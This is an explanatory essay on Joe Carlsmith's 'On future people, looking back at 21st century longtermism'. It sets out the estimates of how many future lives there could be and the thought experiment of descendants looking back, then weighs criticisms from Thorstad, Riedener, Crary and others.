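# Joe Carlsmith's "On future people, looking back at 21st century longtermism"

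## The essay and the picture of the future it assumes

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith posted the essay *On future people, looking back at 21st century longtermism* on the Effective Altruism Forum on 22 March 2021. He asks readers to picture people in the far future looking back at this century and at those who tried to protect the future. Longtermism is the view that improving the long-term future should be a key moral priority today. Many longtermists belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible.

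The essay came from Carlsmith's blog, Hands and Cities. It was also posted on LessWrong, a discussion site whose readership overlaps with the forum's, and an audio version of about 25 minutes followed. The host of the Utilitarian Podcast introduced Carlsmith at the time as a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organisation, and a doctoral student at Oxford. Carlsmith has since finished the doctorate and now works at the AI company Anthropic on the constitution for its model Claude, according to Forethought's profile *Joe Carlsmith*.

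Carlsmith begins by breaking longtermism into three claims: that what happens in the long-term future is profoundly important, that people in the 21st century can foreseeably make lasting improvements to it, and that doing so should therefore be among the main moral priorities of the time. Accepting the first claim does not make someone a longtermist, because they could still doubt that anyone alive today can steer the far future.

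Carlsmith's main example of steering is reducing existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or of a comparable catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity's potential. A collapse from which civilisation could never recover would count, even if millions of people survived.

### The reaction and the facts behind it

Carlsmith thinks that a good deal of careful, practical longtermism runs on something less careful, which the essay labels a "holy sh**" reaction. It has six steps:

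1. The future could hold a huge amount of sentient life, and much else of importance.
2. It could be amazingly good, and the people shaping it could be far wiser, more capable and more aware than anyone now.
3. That is a staggering amount of potential.
4. Extinction, or something like it, would destroy all of that potential. Everything therefore hangs on one fragile planet with nuclear and biological weapons, leaders like Donald Trump (Carlsmith's example) and roughly 150 years of experience with serious technology.
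5. Perhaps other choices made today also affect how that entire future goes.
6. This is a wild and extremely important time to be alive.

Carlsmith separates a description of the future from the awe it inspires, and calls the description the empirical narrative. It holds that the future could be staggering in size and quality, and that it is foreseeably at stake in what people do today. Awe and alarm are responses to this narrative. They add no evidence for it, and they are misplaced if it is false. The opposite failure is to accept every factual claim in the narrative and feel little, and this is the case that interests Carlsmith.

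### Three estimates of how many lives

The most conservative of the essay's three estimates of how many people could live in the future assumes that humanity never leaves Earth. Carlsmith supposes that the planet stays habitable for hundreds of millions of years and supports some ten billion people per century. At the low end, one hundred million years is a million centuries, which gives 10^10 × 10^6 = 10^16 lives, or about a million times as many people as are alive today. *How many lives does the future hold?* (Newberry, 2021) cites an estimate that around 100 billion people have ever lived, so Carlsmith's figure implies 100,000 future people for each of them. The estimate requires no new technology, but it does require humanity to survive for a million centuries.

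Carlsmith is more interested in a future in which humanity's descendants settle the galaxy and perhaps billions of other galaxies. He draws on *Astronomical Waste* (2003), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Bostrom takes the Virgo Supercluster, the large group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way, to contain about 10^13 stars, and supposes that about 10^10 biological humans could live around an average star. That gives 10^13 × 10^10 = 10^23 people alive at the same time. Carlsmith reports the figure accurately, though he slightly strengthens Bostrom's "about" ten billion people per star to "at least" ten billion.

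The rest of this estimate is Carlsmith's own extension. Suppose a population of 10^23 lasts for a hundred billion (10^11) years and each person lives 100 years. That is 10^9 successive lifetimes, for a total of 10^23 × 10^9 = 10^32 human lives.

Bostrom had used the number to estimate how many lives are forgone when space settlement is delayed. If the supercluster could support 10^23 people, each century of delay forgoes that many lives, or over 10^13 per second. He nonetheless concludes that whether settlement ever happens matters far more than when, because galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay that people could realistically cause or prevent lasts years or decades. From a utilitarian standpoint, reducing existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years, since one per cent of a billion years is ten million. This reasoning explains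 why someone impressed by the size of the future might worry about extinction before the pace of progress.

The largest estimate, 10^58, depends on minds that run on computers. It comes from Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, and the unit is a "life-equivalent": one hundred years in the life of a software emulation of a human brain. The calculation goes in this order:

- Very fast self-replicating probes could reach about 10^20 stars before the expansion of the universe carries the rest out of range.
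- A shell of solar collectors around each star could power about 10^47 computer operations per second.
- A typical star shines for about 10^18 seconds, so the total is 10^20 × 10^47 × 10^18 = 10^85 operations.
- Emulating one brain takes about 10^18 operations per second. A century has about 3 × 10^9 seconds, so one life costs roughly 10^27 operations.
- 10^85 ÷ 10^27 = 10^58 lives.

Carlsmith's figure matches the original. *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group guide to the relevant chapter, gives the same two totals, 10^85 operations and 10^58 lives. Bostrom presents the result as a minimum, assuming no alien civilisations occupy the observable universe, and Carlsmith makes a similar assumption for all the cosmic numbers. The assumption is bigger for this estimate than for the previous one because, as Bostrom noted in 2003, the larger the region, the less sure anyone can be that nobody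 else will already have reached parts of it.

Digital minds explain most of the gap between the essay's figures of 10^32 and 10^58, but the region also changes, from one supercluster to everything within reach. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, put the number of *biological* lives possible in the larger region at something like 10^35. For biological life, the 2014 book assumes that one star in ten has a habitable planet, and that each such planet holds a billion people for a billion years, or ten million lifetimes. With 10^19 habitable planets, this gives the same number, 10^19 × 10^9 × 10^7 = 10^35. A reader who thinks software could never be conscious would therefore still be left with about 10^35 possible lives, rather than 10^58.

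All three totals describe what could happen rather than predict what will happen, and none allows for the chance that things go wrong on the way.

### Why a count of lives is only a gesture

These totals affect how good the future would be only if it is good to bring happy people into existence. Many people doubt that it is. Philosophers call this doubt the intuition of neutrality, the idea that we have reason to make existing people happy but no reason to create extra people just because they would be happy.

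Carlsmith had attacked that intuition the week before, in *Against neutrality about creating happy lives* (2021). He imagines a man called Wilbur who has a machine that can create Carlsmith, and who can inspect the whole resulting life in advance. Wilbur gives up a pleasant afternoon walk to operate it. Carlsmith would feel towards Wilbur as he would towards someone who had saved his life. Carlsmith then imagines standing at the machine himself and looking into the life of a possible man called Michael, who would love being alive. Having been glad of Wilbur's choice, Carlsmith cannot be indifferent about whether to create Michael.

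The philosopher Michael Plant objected in the comments that existence cannot be *better for* someone than non-existence, because in one of the two cases there is nobody to compare. Carlsmith answers that Wilbur's act might still be good for Michael, the person he created, without being better for him than the alternative, and that the puzzle about wording is a weak reason to withhold gratitude. Carlsmith claims there is a reason to create Michael but does not claim a duty, and he leaves open how such reasons weigh against the needs of people who already exist. The later essay on future people adopts only the claim that, other things equal, creating a wonderful human life is deeply worthwhile.

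Even so, Carlsmith uses human lives only as a familiar unit for pointing at something that people today are very poorly placed to understand. He does not think they would be the main source of the far future's value. Here the essay relies on his earlier essay about utopia, *Actually possible* (Carlsmith 2021), which distinguishes concrete utopias from sublime ones. Concrete utopias are detailed and tend to resemble the present world with some repairs, while sublime ones lie mostly beyond present understanding. Carlsmith compares the difference between a repaired world and the best possible future to the difference between being asleep and being awake. If that is right, multiplying the value of an ordinary life by a very large number gives at best a lower bound on how good the future could be.

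Talk of vast optimal futures, especially from utilitarians, often suggests a cold, uniform universe "tiled" with identical units of computing matter or pleasure, and many people recoil from it. Carlsmith takes this distaste seriously. He replies that for any cosmic future you dislike, future people could make a better one, since what matters is whether people much wiser than us could do something profoundly good on that scale if they had the chance. Carlsmith thinks they could. This answers the objection that a cosmic future *has* to be bleak, but it doesn't address what future people would actually choose.

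Others suspect that any moral reasoning with 10^58 as an input will be distorted or will override every other concern. Carlsmith calls such hesitations very reasonable and adds that the case for reducing existential risk need not depend on astronomical figures. The essay points to the philosopher Toby Ord's 2020 book *The Precipice* for other grounds. Ord's include what the living owe to past generations and the possibility that humanity is the only intelligent life in the universe.

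Bostrom's paper shows how strong the case remains without the big numbers. If we count only people who exist now or will exist anyway, and assume that none of those now living will survive to enjoy the settled cosmos, extinction would take an average of perhaps 40 years from each of the six billion people alive in 2003, or about 240 billion years of life. Bostrom ranks this alongside world poverty, hunger and disease as a very important concern that does not dominate the rest. So Carlsmith is right that the case survives, but it no longer clearly supports putting existential risk before everything else, and a reader who sets the large numbers aside should expect to give it a more ordinary priority.

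Carlsmith thinks unthinkably large numbers are a poor reason to ignore a possible future.

### Ord's premises and the reader who says "meh"

Carlsmith names two further requirements for a large possible future to give anyone a reason to act. First, the future must be large *in expectation*, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. For example, a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10^16 lives, with nothing otherwise, counts as 10^13. Extinction risks that continue over many centuries could greatly reduce the expected size of the future. Second, people today must be able to affect the future in a way that is foreseeably good and lasts long enough to matter. Carlsmith says that many questions about both requirements remain open, and he does not try to settle them.

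The essay takes its picture of the future from Ord. In this picture, the future is very large and very good in expectation, but humanity, after some 200,000 years, has entered a period of unprecedented danger, which Ord calls the Precipice. Humanity is beginning to develop technologies powerful enough to destroy all its potential, and it is not yet mature enough to handle them. People now living can make a meaningful difference to the level of risk if they act deliberately.

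This picture of the future is most of what a sceptic would want to dispute, and Carlsmith admits that assuming it "is granting a lot." He also gives the sceptic's reply, which is that they would of course be a longtermist if they believed all this, but they don't. He acknowledges, too, that some people can't fault the argument but distrust it anyway. Clever arguments can persuade people of almost anything, so a policy of not acting on them has some merit. The essay doesn't answer either objection.

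The essay addresses people who believe Ord's picture of the future but respond with "meh." Carlsmith thinks that if the picture is even roughly right, "meh" is the wrong response and some version of the six-step reaction is appropriate. He thinks we should keep that reaction in view even while being cautious about how to act on it.

People can feel "meh" about the future for different reasons, which the essay doesn't distinguish. Some find the facts too remote to feel anything about them. Others may think that creating happy people is morally neutral. Their calm would then follow from their ethics, and a more vivid picture would give them no reason to abandon it. They would need the argument about Wilbur and Michael, or a better one. Carlsmith's remedy of looking at the same facts as our descendants would see them suits the people for whom the future is merely remote.

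## How the thought experiment works

Before the scene begins, Carlsmith asks the reader to grant four things:

1. Humans and their descendants spread through the stars and do profoundly good things there for hundreds of billions of years.
2. The existential risks of the 21st century were real and serious.
3. People at the time could foreseeably reduce those risks by acting responsibly, or make them worse by acting irresponsibly.
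4. If humanity had succumbed, no other species, from Earth or elsewhere, would ever have built a future of comparable scale or value.

Carlsmith gives complex civilisations full of wonderful conscious life as an example of the "profoundly good things", but immediately warns that this picture may be misleading.

The first supposition goes beyond Ord's picture, in which the future is large in expectation but might never happen. Carlsmith supposes that it did happen. The other three suppositions determine what kind of past the descendants have. Without real risks, our century would just be an early one. If the risks were real but nobody could do anything about them, the descendants might call us lucky, but they could hardly think that their world had depended on what we did. And if some other species would have filled the galaxies anyway, human extinction would have prevented the descendants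 from existing, but the universe would not have lost most of what is good in it.

The thought experiment also requires the descendants to know what a catastrophe would have destroyed, and that nobody else would have replaced it. Historians seldom know nearly that much about real events. Carlsmith can stipulate this knowledge, but the scene then assumes the four points, so it can't be evidence for any of them.

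### Looking back at one planet

The descendants look back and watch cosmic history run in reverse. Life and value shrink across enormous spans of space and time to a single planet, "ancient earth", a phrase Carlsmith takes from the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Carlsmith sometimes pictures this as a time-lapse film of a huge tree, played backwards. The tree is billions of years old and still intensely alive, with leaves that fill the sky, and it draws back into one fragile seed.

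The descendants then look closely at their origins. They find a species shortly after its industrial revolution, ignorant, foolish and suffering, and in danger of destroying everything that would follow. Carlsmith also describes life starting to improve dramatically and people beginning to see more clearly what was possible.

Carlsmith draws on the astronomer Carl Sagan for the descendants' reaction. Sagan imagined remote generations on many worlds straining to find the blue dot of Earth in their skies. He wrote that they would marvel at "how perilous our infancy" had been and how many rivers we had to cross. Sagan's descendants live around the Solar System and beyond, so most have travelled much less far than Carlsmith's, but the mood is the same. In Carlsmith's more informal version, they say "Whoa", because basically all of history almost didn't happen.

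The future people think of what they see around them and what they know has happened over billions of years, such as discoveries, friendships, bonfires and funerals. They also think of everything they love and what they still hope for before the stars burn out. Carlsmith twice hedges these lists with "akin, perhaps", because he has no idea what such people would have in place of a bonfire. He ends the scene by saying that all of it had once depended on some ten billion humans, who "barely noticed."

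The essay's middle estimate of 10^32 future lives works out to 10^22 for each of ten billion people alive in the dangerous century. The meaning of "almost" is less clear, because Carlsmith attaches no probability to the catastrophe. A one-in-a-thousand risk would still matter a great deal with so much at stake, but "almost didn't happen" would be a strange way to describe surviving it.

### What turning the view round changes

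Carlsmith says that imagining the future people's side can make the "holy sh**" reaction easier to feel, but he doesn't explain why. The explanation that follows is an interpretation.

For us, the far future is only a possibility, and it is easy to stay calm about people who may never exist. Our descendants would look back on the same events as settled history, knowing that they exist but might not have. Most people know a milder version of this feeling. For example, someone who learns that their grandparents met only because one of them missed a train may feel a chill, even though their own existence is no longer in doubt.

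Looking back also makes the loss more concrete. When we look ahead, extinction destroys "potential", or some very large number of lives, and neither gives a person much to miss. People looking back can see that a friendship or a song they love almost never existed. Carlsmith has to base these invented details on human life, so they give the reader something to care about but no new information about what the future holds. The probability of extinction and the amount at stake are the same whether we look forward or back.

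Carlsmith had used a similar thought experiment the week before, about Wilbur and a machine for creating people. In the later essay, the descendants correspond to the grateful person Wilbur could create, and people in the 21st century correspond to Wilbur. The analogy is inexact because Wilbur could inspect the life he was about to create, which people today can't do for the lives that depend on them. Also, being glad of something afterwards doesn't always show that people should have wanted it beforehand. The philosopher Elizabeth Harman (2009) questions this inference with the case of deaf adults who are glad that nobody cured them as babies.

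### Seneca, Whitman and shared reality

So far the descendants have reacted to the century as a whole. In the second step, they notice particular people in it and might feel what Carlsmith calls "shared reality" with them. This is the feeling of reading someone from the past who wrote about future people, or to them, and who had the same basic picture of the world as you do. Psychologists and people who practise Circling (a kind of group conversation) also use the term, but Carlsmith says he doesn't necessarily mean what they mean.

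His first example is the Roman philosopher Seneca, who predicted nearly 2,000 years ago that long research would uncover things then hidden, and that one lifetime would not be enough to study the sky. Reading this, Carlsmith feels like telling Seneca, "You got the basic picture right." He is agreeing with Seneca about facts, because Seneca recognized how much he didn't know and later discoveries in astronomy confirmed it.

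Carlsmith's quotation from Seneca stops just before a sentence that suits his theme even better. In the fuller extract in *Cicero and Seneca*, Seneca says that posterity will be amazed at his own age's ignorance of things so plain to them. He also expected to be forgotten. In John Clarke's 1910 translation of the whole work, *Physical science in the time of Nero*, he reserves many discoveries for ages "when our memory shall have perished." A few lines later he complains that vice is making progress, that the schools of philosophy are dying out and that people are losing discoveries their ancestors had made. A modern reader can share Seneca's view of astronomy without sharing the rest, as Carlsmith grants when he says that Seneca had his eye on the ball "at least in this case."

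It is also unclear how much Seneca knew. The 19th-century historian of science William Whewell called Seneca's faith in boundless scientific progress "a vague and arbitrary conjecture", but allowed that it led him to more detailed guesses, some of which proved correct. Readers feel much the same recognition across the centuries whether the earlier writer had good grounds or was lucky. Even if descendants one day confirmed that longtermists had got the basic picture right, it would remain an open question whether anyone in the 21st century had been entitled to be confident in it.

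Carlsmith draws something more personal from Walt Whitman's poem *Crossing Brooklyn Ferry*. The poem first appeared in 1856 as "Sun-Down Poem" and got its present title in 1860, according to the Walt Whitman Archive. Its speaker is riding the ferry between Brooklyn and Manhattan. Within the first few lines, he turns from the passengers around him to the people who will cross "years hence", and tells them that they are more in his thoughts than they might suppose. A reference essay also titled *Crossing Brooklyn Ferry* compares this with a prose passage in which Whitman tells an imaginary companion on a walk that a view of the two rivers will outlast its viewers.

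Whitman predicts very little here. He says that others will watch the same tide and sunset fifty or a hundred years on, and that he felt what they feel when they look at the river. He also claims to have thought "long and seriously" about his readers before they were born. The other poem, which begins "Full of life", is more direct. Whitman gives his age as forty and the date as the eighty-third year of the States (about 1859), and he addresses someone living a century or any number of centuries later. He says that he was once visible and is now invisible, and that the reader is now the solid one, looking for him. He asks the reader not to be too certain that he isn't there.

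Carlsmith has felt this recognition himself when reading people from the past. He now imagines our descendants looking back at the 21st century, and says he has "some hope" that they might feel something like it towards longtermists, and towards the many other people throughout history who looked to the whole future and thought about what might be possible. The descendants would see a few humans who, with much else demanding their attention, looked up, did some arithmetic and realised that they might be living at the very beginning of something immense.

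Seneca and Whitman show that a reader can feel close to a writer across a long gap, but Seneca wrote only about two thousand years ago. A gap of two hundred billion years would be a hundred million times as long, and nobody knows whether anything like recognition, or even a readable record, could survive it. Whitman could also assume that his readers would have eyes and a river to look at, which someone writing for readers that far in the future could not.

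The descendants respond to this recognition with encouragement. They tell the people of our time that they can see it, not to look away, and to "Go slow. Be careful." They don't blame anyone or rank those who helped above those who didn't. The encouragement is odd if you take it literally, since the descendants already know how everything turned out. The people they address are dead and can't act on "Don't mess up." It makes sense as advice to the reader. Carlsmith treats the future as settled in order to look back from it, then returns the reader to a century in which people can still mess up.

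### Carlsmith's own caveats

Carlsmith then qualifies much of this, calling the image a mix of thought experiment and fantasy, not a forecast or an argument. He says the factual picture behind it may be wrong in key ways. Even if it is right, future people may not think in our terms or share our narratives, and entirely different things about our time may stand out to them.

Sympathetic descendants would also see the longtermists' mistakes, biases and failures. They could tell which parts of the movement were a social game, fanciful or self-serving, and "never, really, real."

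Carlsmith also acknowledges that longtermists could be right about the big picture and act reasonably, and that much or even all of their work could still achieve nothing, because the catastrophe was never coming or the plan was never going to work. Suppose a danger has a one per cent chance of ending humanity this century and a costly programme removes it completely. In 99 out of 100 possible histories, the programme prevents nothing. It may still have been well worth funding, given the risk, but the descendants would be looking back on a single history, most likely one where the money made no difference. Carlsmith adds that they would see what people gave up for this work, including what they left undone in the meantime, along with everything else that mattered about our time.

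The gloomiest caveats do not assume the first supposition. If things go badly, future people might find our grand hopes naive, silly or tragic, the product of a time before things went much more deeply wrong, or there may be no future people to look back at us.

Carlsmith closes by saying that he is mostly restating his opening reaction through a different lens. The lens makes a difference for him, but he isn't sure it will work for anyone who didn't already have that reaction. This is awkward because he wrote the essay for people who accept the facts and say "meh", and who therefore lack that reaction.

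### Bostrom's letter from a possible future

Carlsmith knew of an earlier piece, Bostrom's (2008) *Letter from Utopia*, which he called the best depiction of a sublime utopia he had come across in his essay on utopia. In it, a being of enormous intelligence and happiness from the far future writes to a present-day human. "I am one of your possible futures," the being explains, and it hopes the reader will become it. It also writes on behalf of others who depend on us to make them real, some of them possible futures of children not yet born and some of them artificial persons whom people might one day create.

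The being starts with the reader's best moment, perhaps a time of love or inspiration, before the "soot" of ordinary life settled on it again. It says its own life is as far beyond that moment as the sun is beyond the word "sun" written in yellow ink. It then asks for three technological transformations: secure life against ageing and disease, expand the mind's abilities, and raise well-being while removing the causes of suffering. It gives no detailed plan and advises going easy on "paradise-engineering" until people have the wisdom to do it right.

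Carlsmith supposes that his descendants actually exist, whereas Bostrom's letter writer doesn't exist yet and is pleading to. Carlsmith's descendants look back on a danger that has passed, and the suspense comes from how close they came to never existing. In an older version of the letter (Bostrom 2010), reposted in *“Letter from Utopia” and Other Triple-S Transhumanist Media*, the writer compares it to an invitation to a ball that takes place only if people turn up, and says that the outcome "depends on your actions." Bostrom cut the ball from the 2020 version and softened the second phrase to say that the outcome is something "you can influence." Carlsmith's third supposition is closer to the softer wording, since he assumes only that people can make a difference to the risk.

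Bostrom and Carlsmith also appeal to different motives. Bostrom's being hopes to be the reader's future self and invites the reader to choose its life, so even a fairly selfish reader has a reason to listen. Carlsmith's descendants are other people, billions of years away, and the reader gets nothing from them except perhaps the thought of being understood.

Their advice also differs. Bostrom's being names ageing, stupidity and suffering as the enemies and never mentions human extinction. It defines guilt in Utopia as knowing that "we could have created Utopia sooner." The descendants Carlsmith imagines say nothing about arriving sooner and tell us to go slow. This is closer to Bostrom's own view in *Astronomical Waste*, where he ranks survival above speed.

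Bostrom's letter received a reply before its journal publication. *Letter to Utopia, v1.0* (Miah, 2007), signed "Your Previous Self", asks how the correspondent came to represent everyone and why anybody should trust it. Miah also objects to the opening hope that the letter finds its reader in peace and prosperity, because someone from the future ought to know how little peace there was and how unevenly prosperity was shared. A postscript mentions a second letter, apparently from the Utopians' successors, who say that it has all gone wrong and that everyone should ignore the first letter. The joke works because Bostrom's being can vouch for Utopia only up to the day it writes. Carlsmith rules out such a second letter in his scene by stipulating that things go well for hundreds of billions of years. The people who might write one, who look back on our hopes and find them sad, appear only in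 his caveats.

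## What the imagined descendants can and cannot show

Carlsmith calls his scene an intuition pump, an imagined case that makes a judgement vivid but does not prove it. Some objections are to the scene itself, and a committed longtermist could raise them. Others are to longtermism in general. The philosophers David Thorstad, Stefan Riedener and Alice Crary all criticise longtermism, or strong versions of it. They are not replying to this essay, but their arguments bear on it because the scene relies on some assumptions they dispute.

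### Only survivors look back

Imagining descendants who look back on this century doesn't show how dangerous it is. If the risk of extinction is one in a thousand, 999 out of 1,000 possible histories contain people who can look back, and if the risk is one in two, half do. In both cases, the descendants look back on a young species that survived, and it is equally easy to imagine them saying that history "almost didn't happen".

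Real survivors could get better evidence about the risk by studying records of near-launches and laboratory accidents. Their survival would, if anything, count slightly against a high risk, since survival is about twice as probable with a risk of one in a thousand as with a risk of one in two. Carlsmith stipulates that the danger was real, which is fair when he is addressing people who already believe it.

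Because Carlsmith imagines descendants who survived, his readers also mostly picture a disaster that was avoided, which is more comfortable than picturing one that might still happen. In futures where humanity goes extinct, nobody is left to look back, and he mentions these only briefly among his caveats.

### How large a future to expect

Carlsmith's most conservative estimate is 10^16 future lives, but he adds that the future must also be large in expectation, after allowing for continuing risk. That allowance can be enormous. Suppose ten billion people live in each century and humanity faces a steady 1% risk of extinction per century. The chance of surviving one century is 0.99, the chance of surviving two is 0.99^2, and so on. The expected number of centuries is

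0.99 + 0.99^2 + 0.99^3 + … = 0.99 ÷ 0.01 = 99.

If humanity faced a constant 1% risk of extinction each century, it would last another 99 centuries on average. At ten billion lives per century, that gives about 10^12 expected lives, one ten-thousandth of the 10^16 who would live if humanity lasted the full million centuries. Humanity would have an even chance of lasting roughly 7,000 years and about a one in 10^4365 chance of lasting the full million centuries.

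Thorstad takes this simple model from Ord and develops it in *High risk, low reward*. Many longtermists believe that extinction risk is high and that reducing it is astronomically valuable. Thorstad argues that the high risk undermines the claim of astronomical value. Let *v* be the value of a century and *r* the risk per century. On the model, the value that depends on our surviving this century is *v*/*r*. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction *f* raises the chance of survival by *fr*, so it is worth *fr* × *v*/*r* = *fv*. The risk cancels out because, when it is higher, the same fractional cut removes more risk but protects a shorter expected future. Even removing this century's risk completely is worth only one century of human life. In the example that is ten billion lives, which is a lot but far less than 10^16.

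Carlsmith expects the future to get better and bigger, so assuming that every century has equal value may seem unfair to him. Thorstad also tries a model in which value grows with the square of time, making the tenth century from now worth a hundred times as much as ours. This growth adds most to the value of reducing risk when the risk is assumed to be low. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is worth 4.5 centuries like the present one if the risk is 20% per century, and nearly 50,000 if it is 0.2%.

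A pessimist about the present can still expect a large future if the risk will later fall. Thorstad calls this the time of perils hypothesis: risk stays high for a few centuries, then drops to a very low level if humanity survives. Readers who accept Ord's Precipice already accept something very similar. Suppose the risk is 20% per century for three centuries and one in a million per century afterwards. Humanity then has about a 51% chance of surviving the dangerous period, and the expected future over Carlsmith's million centuries recovers to about 3 × 10^15 lives. His galactic scene requires a much lower risk. For humanity to have even odds of lasting a hundred billion years, the risk would have to average less than one in a billion per century.

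Thorstad thinks the hypothesis lacks good evidence. In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023), he adds that people today may be able to reduce the risk in their own century and perhaps in nearby ones, but have much less control over the risk a million centuries from now.

Matthew Rendall (2024), in *Space settlement and the time of perils*, shares some of the pessimism and suspects that humanity won't last without "a real game-changer". But Rendall's follow-up, *Extinction risk and longtermism*, argues that a constant risk is the wrong model. Nuclear war threatens us for as long as the weapons exist, whereas humanity may face the danger from the arrival of superintelligent AI only once. Rendall puts the chance that something will secure humanity's long-term survival at five or ten per cent. Five per cent of 10^16 is 5 × 10^14, or 500 times the figure for a steady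 1% risk. When a commenter asked why five per cent rather than 0.5 or 50, Rendall answered that it was a subjective judgement, but that 0.5 per cent seemed too low.

Thorstad criticizes this kind of reply in *Epistemics (Part 10)* (2025). He says anyone can name a scenario with enormous stakes, such as a dictator torturing every living being for a very long time, but nobody gives it a 1% chance just because the stakes are high. The time of perils hypothesis combines several strong claims: risk is startlingly high now, it will fall by a factor of at least ten thousand within a few centuries, and it will then stay low without exception for perhaps a billion years. Thorstad doesn't find it obvious that this combination deserves a probability near 1%, or even near 10^-15.

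The philosopher Richard Yetter-Chappell, whose argument Thorstad was criticising, replied in the comments that reasonable people disagree about which claims are implausible, and that Thorstad can't treat his own starting probabilities as the default. In the Earth-bound example, the chance of lasting safety would have to be below one in 10,000 to add less to the expected future than the 10^12 lives expected under a steady 1% risk. Rendall would call a figure that low badly overconfident, and Thorstad would want evidence for anything higher. Carlsmith's descendants can't settle this, because he has placed them in a history where the risk did fall.

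### Who writes the descendants' lines

The imagined descendants' approval adds no authority to longtermism, because Carlsmith decides what they say. Another author could have them thank the people who eradicated smallpox, or question why anyone in the 21st century wrote about them.

Carlsmith uses a similar device in a later interview on the 80,000 Hours Podcast (*#152*; Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023), where he imagines superintelligent aliens watching humanity. They laugh at anyone confident of having solved infinite ethics, the problem of how to compare choices in a universe that may contain infinitely many people. Their reaction is unsurprising, because Carlsmith also thinks such confidence is foolish.

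His defence is that people who already accept the facts need help paying attention to them, rather than an authority. In the same interview he describes waking up each day in a small zone of vivid things, such as his kitchen and the people near him. His brain does much less to model everything else, though it is just as real. He is talking about other people in general, but the point applies at least as well to people who don't exist yet. Similarly, picturing a grateful older self might help a smoker who has decided to quit, even though that older self knows no more about medicine than the smoker does.

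This defence covers only the lines that repeat what the reader already believes. "Go slow" is advice, and it doesn't follow from Ord's view that the risk is high and that people can reduce it. If humanity faces a risk of nuclear war every year until some new institution or technology removes that risk, going slow could mean more years of exposure. There may still be good reasons for caution, but the descendants' advice is not one, because Carlsmith made the descendants up.

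### The few who noticed

The scene is also flattering, because the descendants greet the few people who noticed what was at stake and not, for example, someone who spent the century nursing the sick. Many readers of the Effective Altruism Forum could easily count themselves among the few who noticed.

In *Radical Philosophy*, Crary (2023) accuses longtermists of letting the number of possible future people "drown out current moral problems". Crary is criticizing the whole movement, but the charge fits Carlsmith's scene, where present suffering appears, at the moment of recognition, only as "much else calling for attention". Carlsmith's caveats about the movement's vanity and wasted effort partly answer the charge, but they come after the emotional high point, so a reader can enjoy the greeting and take the caveats less seriously.

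Carlsmith's later interviews are better evidence that he doesn't think longtermists' understanding is complete. He discussed the "perils of futurism" in the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Joseph Carlsmith* in August 2022. According to the introduction to his 80,000 Hours interview in May 2023, he fears that people who overestimate their understanding of the universe will try to commit humanity to one vision of the future, or refuse to cooperate with others.

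In that interview Carlsmith distinguishes "welfare longtermism", which focuses on the welfare of future people, from "wisdom longtermism", which aims for a wise and capable civilisation that can handle questions we can't. He favours the second, broader view and treats future welfare as a lower bound on what is at stake. He warns that even this focus isn't "perfectly safe", and that we should stop hoping for a theory that guarantees our actions won't backfire.

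Carlsmith also praised Seneca again, this time only for realising how little he knew and how much there was to learn. This makes the favoured group harder to join, but it is still flattering to be counted among the humble. A longtermist who enjoys the scene has a reason to examine their motives, but not to change their estimate of extinction risk, which could be high even if everyone worried about it is vain.

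### Riedener and the missing relationship

In *Authenticity, Meaning and Alienation*, Riedener accepts most of longtermists' claims, including the reasons to create happy people and the use of tiny probabilities, but he denies that we should care as much about people in the far future as about people alive now.

Carlsmith's reason is not the passage of time itself. If the whole universe froze at midnight for a thousand years and nobody noticed, you would have just as much reason today to buy your partner a present for a birthday after the freeze. He also doesn't rely on the lack of a relationship. Kinship, gratitude and friendship give you reasons to do more for some people than for strangers, but strangers already have strong claims on you, and the combined claims of a quadrillion strangers would outweigh almost anything. Treating far-future people as strangers therefore wouldn't lower their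 claims enough to avoid that result.

Riedener instead assumes that a good life consists at least partly of things like friendship and achievement, which are good for a person for reasons beyond pleasure or satisfied desires. He also assumes that far-future lives will be radically different from ours, in ways we can hardly guess. He supports this second assumption with longtermists' own descriptions of the future, including Bostrom's letter from Utopia. He could also have cited Carlsmith, who doesn't know what his descendants would have in place of a bonfire.

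Riedener first argues from these assumptions that caring equally about the far future would be inauthentic. He imagines Leah, who teaches Zen in Melbourne but finds meditation tedious and doesn't think she understands the philosophy. She has organised her life around a value she doesn't appreciate. Someone working for people a million years from now is in a worse position, because they don't know what the values are. Perhaps those people will sense magnetic fields and love "schmusic", performances in which magnets move around the audience. We can only want their lives to go well, whatever that involves. A donor to Oxfam can't predict exactly who will benefit or how, but knows the kinds of things that make people's lives good today.

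His second argument is about meaning. Egan donates sperm, and Djamila raises the resulting child, Imani, who lives a very good life. Imani's life adds more meaning to Djamila's than to Egan's, even if Egan could have predicted how well it would go. Imani's friendships, her love of the accordion and her concern for the environment reflect Djamila's care and character. A longtermist's connection to someone in a million years is more like Egan's.

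"Shared reality" offers a bond across any length of time, but it doesn't answer Riedener's objection, which isn't that a bond is missing. The descendants and the longtermists in Carlsmith's scene share a view of history, in which humanity was once young, in danger and full of promise. You could agree with someone about all that and have no idea what makes their life worth living. Whitman was better placed, because he had enjoyed the same river and sunset he expected his readers to enjoy.

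The bond also goes only one way. Modern readers can answer Whitman, but he could only imagine their answers, as Carlsmith imagines those of his descendants. Riedener finds something tragic in the cases of Gregor Mendel, Emily Dickinson and Franz Kafka, whose work succeeded only after they died. Longtermists won't see the results of their work either. If the descendants do feel close to us, the relationship will be part of their lives rather than ours.

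The idea of shared reality does fit with Riedener's acceptance that humanity's flourishing as a species might be a goal that people now can understand and help to achieve. Seneca, Whitman and the descendants could all belong to that long project. The drawback for a longtermist is that such a goal doesn't become more important with every extra trillion people, so it can't outweigh everything else. Carlsmith may not mind, because he says we needn't accept a "totalizing" response to the size of the future. Riedener thinks we should spend much more on the long term than we do, but he objects to the stronger view that our effects on the next century or so matter only as tie-breakers.

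Simran Puri's reply to Riedener, posted in October 2025 and collected for the Effective Altruism Forum's *'Essays on Longtermism' Competition* (2025), argues that a longtermist can reject either of Riedener's assumptions. If pleasure is what makes a life good, we know what we want for future people even if we can't guess what will please them, as Riedener concedes. If friendship and achievement are good in themselves, they may survive great changes in form. For example, early humans knew what company was, though they could never have imagined a video call.

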